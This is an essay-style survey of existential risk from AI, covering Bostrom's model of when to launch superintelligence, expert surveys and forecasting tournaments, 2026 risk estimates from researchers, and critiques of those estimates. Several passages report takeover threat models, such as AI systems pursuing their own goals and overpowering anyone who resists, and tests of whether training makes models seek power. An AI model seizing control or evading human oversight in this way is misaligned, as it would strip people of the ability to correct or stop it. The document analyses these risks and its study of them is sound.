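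His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded and kept everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. When x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

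Delaying the launch of superintelligence is also an option, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. An immediate launch gives everyone an 80% chance of surviving it. After a year's wait, the risk is 18%, but about 2.5% of people have died in Bostrom's model, so the chance of living to see a successful launch is 0.975 × 0.82, which is also about 80%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months for this case. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life by 3% lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

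Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that badly designed pauses could drive the work to less careful countries or let chips accumulate, making later progress more abrupt. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

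An important weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient consents to the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including healthy young people who would rather wait. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He also accepts that people would lose much less by waiting if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing.

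Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other existential risks. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and defend people against engineered diseases. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such continuing dangers against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

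How long it is best to delay launching AI depends greatly on what one is trying to protect. Suppose AI carries a 10% existential risk that falls by a tenth each year, other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, and a successful AI would remove them. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits until another year of safety research would remove no more risk than the other dangers add. This takes roughly 22 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. In Bostrom's basic model for people now alive, the best choice at the same 10% risk is to launch at once.

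### Future generations

The main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out everyone who might live later. He acknowledges this omission and adds in the forum version that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In 2003 he had argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk.

Delaying advanced AI by a year would lose at most about 62 million lives, the number of people who die in a year. If the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, the delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by more than about six in a billion to save more lives than it lost. If only the eight billion people alive today count, it would need to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The smaller threshold depends on the disputed premise that possible future lives count as much as present ones.

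In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that society has to choose between AI now and no AI ever. If people could have the same medical advances a century later at much less risk, future generations would lose very little by the delay.

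Shulman and Thornley write in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument from future generations, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025) agrees in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations count for nothing. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that he could not name the exact amount, but that it was far more than anyone was spending.

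## How probable the catastrophe is, and how anyone could know

How much to spend on reducing the risk from AI depends on the size of that risk, for which Jones had to assume figures such as 1% a year. Experts' estimates differ enormously. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

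### Track records and judgement

Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids from how often large ones have hit the Earth. A long record helps even if the event has never happened. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, an event that has failed to happen in n periods has a chance of

1 / (n + 2)

of happening in the next one. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which gives natural extinction a chance of about 0.05% in the next century. Critch and Krueger get a looser limit of about 1% from a naive use of the rule. They contrast this with human-made dangers, which are too new for humanity's long survival to be much reassurance.

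Nuclear war has a shorter record. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb, so the rule gives an annual probability of 1/79, or about 1.3%. Near misses add some information, though scholars disagree about how close they came to war.

People have never lived alongside AI that could overpower them, so the number of past cases, n, is 0 and the rule gives a probability of 50%. It would also give 50% for AI bringing permanent world peace, so the figure is useless as an estimate of the risk.

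The risk that people misuse AI is easier to estimate than the risk that AI takes control through its own choices. Terrorists and criminals have a history, and researchers can test how much current models would help them, but the risk of AI taking control comes from systems that don't exist yet. Estimates of that risk are judgements, guided by analogies and by arguments such as Carlsmith's, which led him to a probability of about 5%. Practice does little to improve these judgements. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter.

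### Ord's comparison of dangers

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his own estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate (2020) | Compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned | 1 in 10 | 100 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 33 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | the same |
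| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | the same |

He put the total from all causes at 1 in 6, so he thought AI was more dangerous than all the other causes combined. These are one philosopher's judgements from before ChatGPT. They cover only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of a nuclear war could be far higher than 1 in 1,000.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In autumn 2023, it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Random groups of them estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with the cause worded differently for each group.

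| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

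The third median shows how much the wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Nobody saw more than one of the questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups' answers conflicted with each other. Subtracting one group's median from another's therefore can't show how much of the risk comes from misuse.

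Other answers varied just as oddly. As a group, the respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. They also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had seen. The respondents evidently underestimated how fast AI would improve. That doesn't show whether they also underestimated the danger, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

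The median has barely moved since an earlier survey in the same series, cited by Critch and Krueger, in which researchers also gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Opinion may be that stable, or 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very long odds. That is roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Researchers who are used to numbers may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

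Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of self-selection. The audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question before the event, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether debate could bring such estimates closer together. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate at forecasting events up to about two years ahead.

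*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, in which participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers could not practically pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they based part of the reward on how well people predicted what the other participants would say. They also offered money for persuading others.

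The table's median forecasts for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion below it. The table also includes the specialists' widely reported figure for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
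| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | about 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups were furthest apart in percentage points on AI and closest on nuclear war, but their proportional disagreement was similar, with the specialists' figure roughly eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so much of the gap may reflect a general difference in outlook rather than anything about AI. Recruitment may also have contributed, because about 42% of the specialists had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

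Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. Some participants blamed the format, in which they read strangers' hurried notes and could wait a week for a reply. About half of the specialists dropped out.

The updated version of *Why They Disagree*, which analyses podcast interviews, suggests that the deeper disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Facts about today's systems don't settle either question. The two agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable.

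By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models explains all four, so they are not independent and the evidence is much weaker. The evidence also concerns only how capable AI becomes, not whether it would turn against people.

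Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, though the specialists did worse on some, such as the price of green hydrogen. The typical participant did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change. Short-term accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about existential risk, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

### Estimates from 2026

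IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI. They did so in three anonymous rounds, reading each other's reasons in between, and gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation, or losses of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The experts' most frequent concerns were weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power. Because a disaster can meet this definition without being existential, the study is mostly evidence about general technological risk.

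In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low.

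Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. According to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He put the chance of this at about a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hoped the real chance was much lower because they wouldn't.

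Hubinger estimates the chance that everyone dies, while Christiano estimates the chance of a takeover, which some or most people might survive. The two estimates also cover different periods. Both could be right if, for example, there were a 40% chance of a takeover within ten years and a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, which would make the chance of extinction about 13%. Christiano's figures imply that the danger is growing, because a steady 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years.

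Christiano said he had no quantitative model and no comparable class of past events, so any number was a subjective opinion. Hinton called 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

### Claims that nobody can check

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, object that people can judge such scenarios more or less plausible but can't prove or disprove them. If everyone is alive in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, which allowed for an almost 90% chance of survival.

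Uneventful years do count against a high estimate, but not by much. Suppose a reader thinks Christiano's 15% over three years and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be right. After three years without a takeover, the reader should give Christiano's figure a probability of

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) = 46%

instead of 50%. Estimates of nuclear war have the same problem.

Defenders can answer that the premises can be tested even if the conclusion can't. Experiments can show whether training makes models seek power, and METR has measured whether AI speeds up AI research. Such tests help only if believers and sceptics expect different results. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so evidence from the next few years may often fit both views. Worried writers can still make their claims easier to check by saying in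 advance which results would lower their estimates.

### Unstated assumptions

Bareis and colleagues also examined how academic papers make the danger seem plausible. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of journal articles and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and papers not mainly about existential risk from AI, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious before it escaped control, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed the infrastructure AI depends on, or what people and governments would do in response.

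The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers but doesn't affect an argument about agents, which need not be conscious. The review also missed much of the debate. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate it, and their search ended long before the incidents of 2026. Neglecting infrastructure is a more serious failing, since people have some power over an AI that needs them to run power stations and chip factories.

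Benthall, who develops software for modelling groups of interacting agents, makes a similar complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026). He breaks risk down into

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Everyone's life is exposed, but Benthall thinks people who raise the alarm seldom specify the hazard or explain why humanity would be vulnerable to it. If AI helped someone make a lethal virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and the relevant evidence would come from biology. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, people might eventually make it without AI, so governments should invest in public health in any case.

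That is good advice about misuse, although a few extra years before the virus appeared could be enough to develop a vaccine. It doesn't deal with AI that chooses its own methods, which might look for another route if one were closed. Benthall does discuss the possibility of AI dominating humanity, and suggests studying how some people have dominated others in the past and how easily people could sabotage AI's supplies of energy and parts. RAND's work on extinction is one of the few studies to have examined vulnerability in this way.

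### Who gains from alarm

Benthall also notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. A product that might end the world sounds very powerful, and strict rules could hurt smaller competitors more than large ones. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats a point from the technology site Gizmodo that some safety organisations also raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation.

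A warning is weaker evidence when the people giving it have a stronger motive to exaggerate. Suppose insiders would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. A warning should then double the odds, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 9.5%. If they would warn equally often in either case, a warning should leave the estimate unchanged.

Some of the warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His post followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of an "existential threat to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so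 the warning is weak evidence in either direction. Companies that want to avoid regulation also have a motive to play down the danger.

### Attention to present harms

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, for example through biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues restate this as the Distraction Argument, which has two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

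Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Academics, politicians and campaigners, as well as executives, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More investment could also fund work on both present and future problems. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of AI researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so taking extinction seriously evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about nearer dangers.

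Legislators have limited time, however, and Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think it has gone to the wrong problems. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill against catastrophic harm from AI that the governor vetoed. Whether this was a bad use of time depends partly on the remedy. Safety tests and legal liability can also reduce everyday harms, whereas a ban on superintelligence wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan by a biased program. The objection is about priorities, so it can be right even if the risk is real, but setting priorities requires some estimate of that risk.

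### Acting on a small and uncertain probability

According to IDM, many official risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require safeguards. A much lower probability can justify action when everyone might die. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, applied to the eight billion people alive, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

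Some sceptics think the true figure is lower still. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in From the New World, criticises the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance, because probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million. The essay also argues that past technological revolutions slowed down long before anything like superintelligence appeared.

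This is a good reason not to treat 1% as a minimum. But the failures that could lead to an AI catastrophe may have common causes, so they may not be independent in the way coin tosses are. Bostrom's point about flawed calculations also applies to sceptics. Someone who is 99% sure of an argument that the risk is one in a million, but would put it at 10% if the argument were flawed, should estimate it at about 0.1%.

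Allowing for error can also be taken too far. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward made it wise to believe in God. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives on average. By this reasoning, anyone with a frightening enough story could demand almost any sacrifice. An equally unlikely story could support the opposite policy, for instance that a ban on AI would prevent the one invention that could save humanity. A probability is a poor guide to action when its only support is that nobody can rule it out. The case for AI risk has more support, including experiments on real AI agents, though these are still far from showing that AI could or would take over.

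Precaution also goes too far when it creates a danger as large as the one it removes. If worldwide surveillance reduced the risk from AI by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two, it would make an existential catastrophe more likely.

Choosing a drastic measure before finding out whether it is necessary can also be wasteful. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and a long halt to AI development would remove it but do as much harm as a 3% risk. The average risk is about 5%, so the halt is better than doing nothing. If research could first show which figure was right, people would halt only in the dangerous case, and the average loss would fall from 3% to about 1.6%. This is a strong reason to fund research and give outside investigators access to AI companies, provided the results come early enough to prevent the catastrophe.
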